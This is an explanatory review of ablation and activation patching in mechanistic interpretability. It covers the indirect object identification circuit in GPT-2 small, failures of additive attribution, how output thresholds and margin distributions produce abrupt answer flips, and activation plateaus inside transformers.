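# Abrupt effects of removing neural network components, and the limits of crediting behaviour to single units

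## What is ablation, and what is it supposed to show?

Ablation is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher replaces the output of one part of the network with a value meant to carry no information about the task, lets the rest run as usual, and compares the answer with the one from an unmodified run. Ablation is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what its internal parts compute. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), researchers use it to find the parts behind a behaviour, to estimate how much each part contributes, and to check whether a model has lost knowledge that its developers tried to delete.

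The damage caused by removing a part is often a poor guide to the part's importance, though all of these uses assume it is some guide. Removing a tiny part can wreck a model, while removing one that plainly matters can change almost nothing.

### Inside a transformer

The language models in these experiments are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019). The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The layers do all the processing, and the stream only carries the sum from one layer to the next.

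Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position in the text, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of the information there to the stream at the current position. When a head puts a large weight on a token, researchers say that it attends to that token. The other part of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a single number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all. The heads in a layer run in parallel and add their outputs separately, so a researcher can remove one without changing the outputs of the others in that layer.

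After the last layer the model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logit $\ell_t$ of each token $t$ into a probability:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_v e^{\ell_v}}$$

Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so the token with the highest logit is also the most probable. A model set to always choose the most probable token outputs that one.

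A component, or unit, is any part of a network that a researcher can intervene on separately: a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in activation space (a fixed combination of the numbers in a vector). Nobody has shown that networks naturally divide into these units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things.

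### A sentence with two names

Much of the evidence on ablation comes from one small task, called indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on incomplete sentences of the form "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the main alternative is "John". A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

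Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 attention heads. Researchers call such a set of components, with the connections between them, a circuit. Three of the heads, called name-mover heads, attend strongly to "Mary" at the final word, "to", and copy it, which raises the logit of "Mary". They are heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10, counting from zero. Other heads detect the repeated "John" and steer the name-movers away from it. Wang and colleagues tested the copying without ablation, by putting the internal vectors for various names through each name-mover's weights as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

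They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the main alternative, which here are "Mary" and "John". Over 100,000 prompts, the margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Because softmax is exponential, a margin of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The answer flips when the margin passes zero, so the margin can change a lot without changing the answer. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), one ablation in a different model, OLMoE 1B-7B, cut the IOI margin from 3.95 to 0.95 but left the top answer unchanged, so counting correct answers would have shown no effect.

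### Clean runs, ablated runs and patched runs

An experiment starts with a clean run, in which the model processes the sentence about Mary and John without intervention and the researcher records the margin. The researcher then runs the same sentence again with one component's output overwritten. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a very simple way to do this. Each component's output is multiplied by a gate just before it joins the residual stream, and the gate is 1 for components that stay and 0 for the one being removed. If a name-mover head's gate is 0, the head adds nothing to the stream, but the model's learned parameters don't change.

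The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many sentences, and resample ablation with its output on a different sentence.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one chosen input into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of one MLP layer, then runs "The Colosseum is in" with the saved output replacing the layer's own. If the logit of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the layer carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The two sentences are otherwise alike (both are in English and both state a location),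 so the patch preserves the information they share. Zeroing the layer would remove that shared information along with the landmark, and the researcher could not tell which loss had changed the output.

A component's total effect is how much the margin changes from the clean run to the altered one, including any responses by later components to its absence. Its direct effect is only what its output adds to the final logits without passing through later components. For example, the heads that detect the repeated "John" act at the position of the second "John", but the model predicts from the stream at "to". Only components at that last position can add to the prediction directly, as McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues explain in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). These heads therefore have no direct effect on the answer, and any total effect they have must come through later heads. A name-mover's output,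 by contrast, goes straight into the logits.

A researcher can measure a component's direct effect without ablation by multiplying the component's output in the clean run by the unembedding. This is called direct logit attribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) applies it to a pair of tokens, where a positive result means the component favours the first token over the second.

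### The argument from brain lesions

The practice of inferring what a part does from the effects of damaging it comes from neurology. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* begins its account with Broca and Wernicke in the nineteenth century, and gives patient H.M. as one of the most famous later cases. Surgeons removed part of H.M.'s medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, which left the patient with a severe inability to form new memories. Brenda Milner and colleagues studied H.M., and neuroscientists inferred from their work that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories.

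The argument is attractive because it concerns causes. A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, but only interfering with the region shows how performance changes without it. Neuroscientists trust the inference more when the damage is selective. *Methods matter* describes the classical pattern, the double dissociation, in which a lesion in one place impairs function A and spares B, and a lesion elsewhere impairs B and spares A.

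Put baldly, the inference runs: if a behaviour disappears when someone removes a part, that part produced the behaviour. It has a respectable philosophical ancestor in David Lewis's account of causation, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, take as the starting point for interpretability research. On that account one event depends causally on another if it would occur given the other and would not occur without it. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, applied the lesion version to image classifiers. They reasoned that deleting an important neuron should do a lot of damage and deleting an unimportant one very little, and used the damage as their measure of importance. (By that measure, neurons that respond only to cats turned out no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.)

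A network is in many ways a better subject for ablation than a brain. McGrath and colleagues note that the experimenter knows every parameter, can read every internal value, and can intervene as often as needed. Better access does not remove the logical limits of ablation, though. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, finding that a lesion of X impairs Y shows that damage to X is sufficient to impair Y. Damage elsewhere might impair it too.

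Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried ablation on a system that engineers understand completely. They removed transistors one at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether it could still start each of several video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped every game. A smaller group affected only one game each, so a researcher relying on lesions would have concluded that there was a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game.

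Brains pose the opposite difficulty, because patients recover. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* asks whether a region still counts as necessary if the symptoms last only until surviving circuits adapt. Neural networks might seem to avoid this problem, because an ablated model does no learning between the removal and its answer, so it has no time to recover as a patient does.

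### The additive picture

Lesion reasoning yields a yes or a no. To get amounts, researchers turn to the arithmetic of the residual stream. The final stream is a sum of component outputs, and the margin is very nearly a linear function of that stream, so the margin splits into a sum as well:

$$\text{margin} = c_0 + c_1 + \dots + c_n, \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, h_i \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

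Here $h_i$ is what component $i$ adds to the stream at the last position, $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the columns of the unembedding for the two names, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which the model rescales the stream at the end. The term $c_0$ collects the original embedding and any constants. Each $c_i$ is a direct effect. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, it shifts a little whenever any component changes. McGrath and colleagues and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) both hold $\sigma$ at its value from the clean run, which makes the contributions add.

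Up to this point the formula is bookkeeping for a single clean run. It becomes a prediction about ablation once one assumes that removing a component leaves all the other contributions as they were. Zero ablation of a set $S$ should then give

$$\text{margin after removing } S = \text{margin} - \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

In an invented example, the margin is 3.5, of which the embedding contributes 0.5 and heads A, B and C contribute 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5.

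- Larger removals do proportionally more harm. Halving A's output costs 0.75, removing A costs 1.5, and removing all three heads costs 3.0.
- Separate effects add up. Someone who has measured A alone and B alone knows that losing both will cost 2.5, and need not run the experiment.
- The order of removal does not matter. B accounts for a loss of 1.0 whether it goes first or after A. (The model ends up in the same state either way; the prediction is about how much of the loss falls to each step.)

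Heimersheim and Nanda know the exceptions well but still advise that "most effects from patching are linear and additive in logit space". They give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. In the IOI sentence, this increases the correct name's margin over the repeated name by 1, whatever the margin was before.

Experiments contradict each of these predictions. On proportion, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the IOI margin by 3.68, less than the drop of about 4.7 from ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit. This could happen simply because some heads work against the right answer, so removing them raises the margin, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute it to interactions between heads. On addition, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional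 Co-Ablation*, removed the three name-movers along with eight other heads and found 1.9 times the damage predicted by summing the separate effects. Order also matters in this experiment, because removing the eight other heads, which researchers call backup heads, has little effect while the name-movers are in place and much more once they are gone.

Removing a tiny part of a network can have a very large effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports an experiment on OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Setting a handful of those weights to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 9.59 to 42,024.

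The name-mover heads are the reverse case. They attend to the right name, copy it, and send their output straight to the logits. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the margin fell by 5%. Gong and colleagues removed the same three heads on prompts with a starting margin of 2.57, and the margin changed by 0.28.

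## How can a small change inside a network flip its answer?

A small change can flip the answer partly because the last step of the computation picks the token with the highest logit. When a component's contribution shrinks a little, every logit changes a little, but the output token stays the same until its margin over the runner-up passes zero, then switches abruptly.

Suppose a model has a margin of 1.5 on some prompt, with ten units contributing 0.2 each and the rest of the network contributing −0.5. Suppose also that the contributions add exactly, so removing any of the ten units lowers the margin by 0.2 whatever else is missing. If only the two candidates count, the probability of the right answer is $1/(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$.

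| Units removed | Margin | Two-way probability of the right answer | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.818 | right |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.786 | right |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.525 | right |
| 8 | −0.1 | 0.475 | wrong |
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.378 | wrong |

The first seven removals leave the right answer in place and the eighth flips it, although all the units contributed equally. Whichever unit the researcher removed eighth would have flipped the answer. The model hardly changes at that step, since the two-way probability of the right answer only falls from 0.525 to 0.475. A researcher who removed each unit alone and looked only at the output would conclude that none of the ten matters, because every run would still give the right answer, with a margin of 1.3.

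For this reason, *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* recommends reporting the change in margin with the change in accuracy. Besides the OLMoE result, it found a second model and task where ablating a circuit shrank the margin but left the top answer almost unchanged.

Real components also differ in the size and sign of their effects, so removing more of them doesn't always bring the answer closer to flipping. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), researchers removed up to 126 features (directions in activation space) from a model that answers True or False, starting with the most important. After 96 removals, the average margin had fallen from 2.28 to 0.10, and 31% of the answers had flipped. Removing the last 30 raised the margin to 1.87 and reduced the flipped answers to 10%, because those low-ranked features had been lowering the margin.

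### Cliffs and slopes

Researchers usually measure accuracy over many prompts, and each prompt has its own margin. Suppose that the margins follow a normal distribution with mean $M$ and standard deviation $s$, and that an ablation lowers all of them by the same amount $d$. The model still answers a prompt correctly if its original margin was larger than $d$, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{M-d}{s}\right)$$

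where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. This is a special case of a definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), where a benchmark's accuracy is the probability that some continuous score exceeds a threshold.

Here are two tasks with the same average margin, $M = 1.5$, under the same damage:

| Loss $d$ | Accuracy if $s = 0.3$ | Accuracy if $s = 1.5$ |
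| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 95% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 37% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 25% |

When the margins are close together, they all reach zero at about the same time and accuracy drops suddenly. When they are spread out, some prompts fail early and others late, so accuracy declines gradually. The units are the same in both tasks, and each is worth 0.2. Removing the first one barely changes accuracy on the narrow task but lowers it by 3.4 percentage points on the wide one. Removing the eighth lowers accuracy by 26 points on the narrow task and 5 on the wide one.

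If GPT-2 small's margins on the two-name sentences are roughly normal, the formula gives them a standard deviation of about 1.45, based on their average of 3.56 and the model's 99.3% success rate. With that spread, accuracy would fall gradually as the margins shrank. Lowering every margin by one logit would still leave the model right 96% of the time.

A uniform loss is a simplification. If the loss varies between prompts with standard deviation $r$, independently of the margin, then $\sqrt{s^2+r^2}$ replaces $s$ and the curve flattens. The more serious question is whether a prompt's clean margin predicts whether its answer will flip. The best evidence comes from model compression, where engineers store a network's weights or activations less precisely, which slightly disturbs the whole network.

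*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) found that when Llama 2 70B was compressed, the answers that changed were mostly those where the top two options had been close. Wrong answers tended to have smaller margins between these options than right ones, and they changed more often. About as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong, so overall accuracy hid much of the change. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports a similar test on image classifiers converted to run on phones. For two of the networks, a randomly chosen image whose label flipped had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unflipped one at least 90% of the time. The relation did not hold for conversions that had damaged accuracy overall, so the formula suits mildly damaged networks but is of little use for one that has stopped working.

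Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derived the rate of flips for small disturbances and compared it with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of decisions that change is approximately

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(0)\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the density of margins at zero and $\mathbb{E}|\Delta|$ is the average size of the shift in margin. The half is there because compression raises margins about as often as it lowers them, and only a shift towards zero can flip a decision. Removing a component that favours the right answer lowers most margins, so the half would not apply to it, but the density still would. An ablation with a small effect can only flip answers that were already close to flipping.

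Larger interventions can flip an answer even when the top two classes are not nearly tied. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran each under different technical conditions. Changes in rounding flipped labels only where the top two classes were nearly tied. In some models, padding the text with blanks changed the position number of every real word, which flipped labels across a wide range of confidence.

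A sudden drop in an accuracy curve is therefore hard to interpret. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied language models that grade text, and ablated the connections of a proposed circuit one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. On every task, accuracy held fairly steady until a critical number of connections had been removed, then collapsed. Classification tasks withstood more removals than rating tasks, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. That may be right, but ten units with no redundancy produce the same curve if the margins are large and similar in size. Plotting the average margin against the number of removals would help distinguish the two explanations. Without redundancy, the average margin should fall from the first removal on, in proportion to each connection's contribution.

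### Jumps that come from the scoring

The same arithmetic is at issue in a dispute about large language models. Researchers call some abilities, such as adding four-digit numbers, emergent because they seem to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed cases appeared under two scoring rules. Multiple-choice grading gives one point if the right option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise, which is the threshold described above. Exact string match gives a point only if every token is right.

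Exact-match scoring produces a jump in a different way. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets an answer of $L$ tokens right with probability $p^L$. For a five-token answer, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the score from 3% to 17% to 59%. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly over the same steps, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's outputs on two arithmetic tasks by the number of tokens that would need correcting, and the jump became a steady improvement. For LaMDA, a family of Google models, they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the truth.

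The strongest reply is that some jumps remain under continuous measures. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed three models through training and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until the training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and only then began to rise. The probability of the right option began to rise at the same point. (The Brier score had been improving before that, though Du and colleagues note that a better Brier score need not mean better performance on the task.)

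In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey since updated, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) also object to the replacement measure. If the right sum is 9724 and a model outputs 2724, the answer has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. They also describe work by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying the random seed. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the chance of success rose smoothly with size. Both sides of the dispute could therefore be partly right, since a single run does jump but the chance of a jump changes gradually.

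There is a further objection even if the arithmetic is right. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are a series of hurdles, and failing one can ruin the rest. For these tasks, users care about the score that changes sharply.

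For ablation the dispute is easier to settle, because the researcher has the logits and can check whether the margin also drops suddenly. If the margin falls smoothly while accuracy collapses, the threshold at the output explains the collapse, but if the margin drops suddenly too, the cause must lie earlier in the network. Probability is also continuous, but it is a poorer check because equal falls in the margin can change it by very different amounts. With two possible answers, a fall in the margin from 6 to 3 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953, while a fall from 3 to 0 lowers it to 0.5.

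### One changed token, a different text

A language model writes by choosing a token, adding it to the input and running again. Each token depends on the ones already chosen, so one changed token can change everything that follows.

Rounding error is the smallest disturbance that can flip a network's answer. Computers store logits with limited precision, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) measured the effect using a method that checks several tokens in one pass instead of one at a time, which would not change the output in exact arithmetic. Of 2,700 generated texts of up to 100 tokens, 94% were identical to the standard output. The others departed from it at 47 distinct points, and at least half of these had an exact tie between the top two logits. The largest gap between the top two logits at any of these points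 was 0.023, compared with a median of 3.0 over all positions. Two thirds of the divergent texts later matched the standard output again for a run of eight tokens, and the rest stayed different.

Outputs diverge more often with a coarser number format, and the share that have diverged grows with length. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), 32% of 150 outputs had diverged by the 64th token and 60% by the 128th. A constant risk of about 0.7% per token would give 37% and 60%, so the figures are close to what we would expect if each new token had roughly the same small chance of meeting a near-tie. On a set of maths word problems, the top two logits were within 0.25 of each other at 5.6% of positions.

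Small changes can have large consequences when a model reasons at length. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so it wrote "have" instead. Yuan, Li and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on a set of competition maths problems under twelve hardware set-ups. With 16-bit numbers, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared with 32-bit numbers.

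Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for tokens where a different choice can change the rest of a text. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then replaced each token of the answer with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and let the model continue 30 times from each. One question asked the model to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token the model wrote "Mia", and from then on it almost always ended with Mia Sara. Had it written "Robin" there, the outcome would have been completely different. Some of the decisive tokens were less obvious, such as a choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" in a maths problem. On 30 questions per task, Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in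 the likely outcome in 63% of the answers on a letter-joining task, 43% on MMLU and none on a simple coin-flip task.

An ablation that lowers a logit by only 0.1 can produce a completely different paragraph if the top two tokens were nearly tied. A researcher who compared the two paragraphs might credit the component with choosing the subject. To avoid this, Felicio feeds the same fixed text to the original and altered models and compares their predictions at each position, which is called teacher forcing.

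### Twelve neurons and The Lion King

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) has the most complete measurements in this literature of how a model approaches a flip. It builds on a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", then answered "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons in such a group must be removed to flip the answer, and whether removing different ones would also flip it.

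Study 2 of the paper uses two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to identify Simba (the bridge) and then Scar (the answer). Yavuz wrote 20 of these chains and tested them on three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. A chain counted for a model only if the model answered both steps and the full question correctly, with a margin of at least 1 between answer and bridge. That left 11 chains for Qwen, 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

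For each chain, Yavuz chose the six MLP neurons with the strongest measured effects and six more that came next in a ranking by estimated effect. Yavuz then patched all 12 at the last token of the prompt, using values from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), where the right answer is the bridge. This pushed the margin below zero in 10 of 11 chains for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. The models then began their written answer with the bridge in 9, 9 and 8 chains, respectively. Patching 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

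Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all. On the *Lion King* chain, the margin fell smoothly as the subsets grew. The answer flipped when the margin crossed zero, which took at least 4 neurons in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma. Across all the chains that flipped, this minimum ranged from 1 to 8 neurons, with a median of 4 in Qwen and 2 in the other models. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted a subset's effect fairly well, though the actual effect was on average only about 80% of the sum.

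The neurons were also fairly specific to their chain. The subsets ranked almost identically on rephrasings of the same question, but on other chains the same 12 neurons cost only 9 to 18% of the margin, compared with 150 to 190% on their own. Their effect wasn't purely a matter of inserting "Simba", however. When Yavuz patched in values from the full question of an unrelated chain, the margin still fell by 85 to 92%, so part of the flip comes from disrupting the original answer. (In Study 1, on capital cities, values from other questions made almost no difference.)

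In 17 of the 28 chains that the full group flipped, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Such pairs were much more common where the model had been less confident. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a margin of 4 or more.

The ten equal units from the start of this section behave in the same way, so this pattern is not necessarily a sign that unsure models contain duplicate mechanisms. With a margin of 1.5, it takes eight units to flip the answer, and any two sets of eight out of ten share at least six units. With a margin of 0.7, four units would be enough, so two separate sets of four could each flip the answer. Only the margin differs between the two cases. If the effects of Yavuz's neurons added exactly, a group could normally contain two separate flipping subsets only if removing the whole group lowered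 the margin by more than twice its original size, which is easier when the margin is small. Because removing subsets together has less effect than the sum of their separate effects, groups with a slightly smaller total effect can also contain two such subsets.

The evidence for a link to the model's confidence is thin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results, and calls the analysis exploratory. There are at most 11 chains per model, the same chains recur across models, and the low-margin chains may differ from the others in more than their margin. The logits were also coarse, with measurement noise of up to half a logit in one model. Finally, Yavuz identified the separate subsets by margin alone and did not check that each one changes the written answer.

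### A flip from one right answer to another

In all these cases the rival answer was wrong, but *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) reports a flip between two correct answers. The paper's eight-layer transformer, trained to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing one placement at a time, completed 97.5% of new grids correctly. The paper identifies 91 neurons in the model's last MLP layer that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. An active neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell by about the same amount. This makes the model fill in that cell next but doesn't select the digit, which earlier layers have already ranked first in 98.8% of cases.

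Kniazev and Fijalkow then took 1,000 positions where two cells were ready to fill, and mean-ablated the neuron or neurons for the cell that the model was about to choose. The logit of that placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The logit of the other placement rose by only 0.66, but most of the lost probability went to it because it was the next most likely placement. The two logits had been close before the ablation. If the probabilities had been 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the logits would have differed by 0.4, and a small fraction of the 11.4 drop would have reversed their order.

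This is a very large effect by the usual measure, because the model's chosen move has lost more than half of its probability. But the replacement move is equally valid, and the model can still fill in the first cell later. A researcher who counted changes from the original output would conclude that the neuron was essential, even though counting illegal moves would show little or no damage.

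## Are there thresholds inside the network as well as at its output?

An answer can also change abruptly because of what happens earlier in the network, before the model picks the top token. Several groups have found that a model's output barely responds to a small disturbance in an early layer, then changes a great deal once the disturbance passes a certain size.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, reported such a threshold inside GPT-2 small. They ran the model on ten-token pieces of web text and rotated the last token's residual stream vector, near the start of the network, towards a random direction without changing its length. The predicted probabilities hardly changed up to an angle of about 40 degrees. They call this flat stretch an activation plateau. The plateau was missing when they started from an artificial vector with random entries,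 so it does not simply show that GPT-2's early layers have little influence.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also found flatter plateaus around real activations than around artificial ones. They pushed real activations in a straight line and looked for the point where the final layer's output changed fastest. On average, this point came after a push of about 21 towards another real activation and 26 towards an artificial one. These are large disturbances, since a typical activation at that layer has a length of about 56.

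### From one prompt to another

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between the activations of two real prompts. Let $A$ and $B$ be the residual-stream vectors after the first layer, at the last token of each prompt. The researcher runs the first prompt but replaces $A$ with a mixture, $A + \alpha(B-A)$, where $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. If $F(X)$ is the vector that comes out of the last layer when $X$ takes the place of $A$, the output has moved by

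$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B-A)) \rVert_2$$

The prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in" call for different continuations ("quiet" and "a"). For this pair, the distance in Qwen2-0.5B stayed low at first, jumped, and then levelled off near its final value. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the distance rose almost in a straight line.

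Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, where the output hardly changes, and narrow borders, where it changes quickly. If they are right, the two house prompts lie in different regions, while the mist and dust prompts share one. The straight line is weaker evidence than the jump, because the plots show $d(\alpha)/d(1)$, which ends at 1 whether the total change was large or tiny.

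The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed much the same curve as the distance, so the jump between the house prompts is not just an effect of scoring.

For a broader test, Janiak and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. Because the passages were unrelated, $\alpha = 1$ put one passage's last vector into the other's context, a combination that no real text would produce. Untrained models gave nearly straight median curves. The curves became steeper during training, and in the OLMo and Qwen2 families they were steeper in larger models. Starting after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother curve that still jumped.

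GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B using rotations, so not all Gemma models are exceptions.

### Regions and linear pieces

Stable regions are easy to confuse with polytopes, which divide activation space much more finely. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their input is negative and pass the input on unchanged when it is positive. As long as no neuron switches between these states, the network's output is a linear function of its input. Each polytope is the small piece of the space where one combination of states holds. Crossing from one polytope to the next changes the slope of the output but does not make it jump.

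Janiak and colleagues found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had a different sign at the two ends of an interpolation, although the path usually crossed only one border between stable regions. The true number of sign changes along the path is higher, because the count covers only one layer and misses any gate that switched and then switched back. This is only indirect evidence about the size of the stable regions, which nobody has measured.

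### How the steepness builds up

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found that no single layer of GPT-2 Large produces the jump. Each layer after the interpolation made the flat parts a little flatter and the border a little steeper. The number of layers between the interpolation and the measurement mattered most, though early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than late ones.

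Freezing only the attention layers, by setting their output to its average over the whole interpolation, changed the curves slightly, but freezing only the MLPs in the same way removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer, gave almost the same curves as the original. Neurons switched on or off more often at the border than elsewhere, so the small linear pieces are packed more closely there.

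An invented example shows how gentle steps can add up to a cliff. Let $x$ be a position between prompt A (0) and prompt B (1), and suppose that every layer moves it to

$$\frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$$

One layer moves an input of 0.45 to 0.40 and an input of 0.55 to 0.60, which is too small a change to call a threshold. Five layers move the same inputs to 0.002 and 0.998. The slope at the midpoint doubles with each layer, from 2 after the first to 32 after the fifth, but the curve stays smooth.

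Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe a similar landscape in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They moved along a circle from one activation to another and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed. Between two activations from real text, the output changed slowly near each end and fast at a barrier somewhere in between. Artificial pairs with matching statistics generally had no barrier. A random real pair had a higher barrier than a random artificial pair at least 94% of the time.

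Some of these basins correspond to languages. In Llama, tokens from English, Chinese and Greek articles fall into separate basins, the largest being English. To test whether the basins matter, Finlayson and colleagues pushed 10,000 English activations towards Chinese, sizing each push to end at the lowest point of the neighbouring basin. The model's top token was then Chinese in 69.1% of cases, compared with 68.1% for the best push of a fixed size. On a different source of text, the figures were 77.9% and 74.8%. The advantage is statistically significant but small, so most of the push's success does not depend on locating the basins.

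### Noise from sharing a space

One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so each active feature also produces a faint reading on others. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.036 in magnitude. Fifty active features of strength 1 would together produce a false reading of about 0.25 on an inactive feature.

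If every layer passed on small, noisy readings, the noise would build up. A layer that filtered out readings below, say, 0.5 would remove most of the noise while keeping the real signals. It would also remove other small disturbances, including any a researcher introduced, which would produce a plateau.

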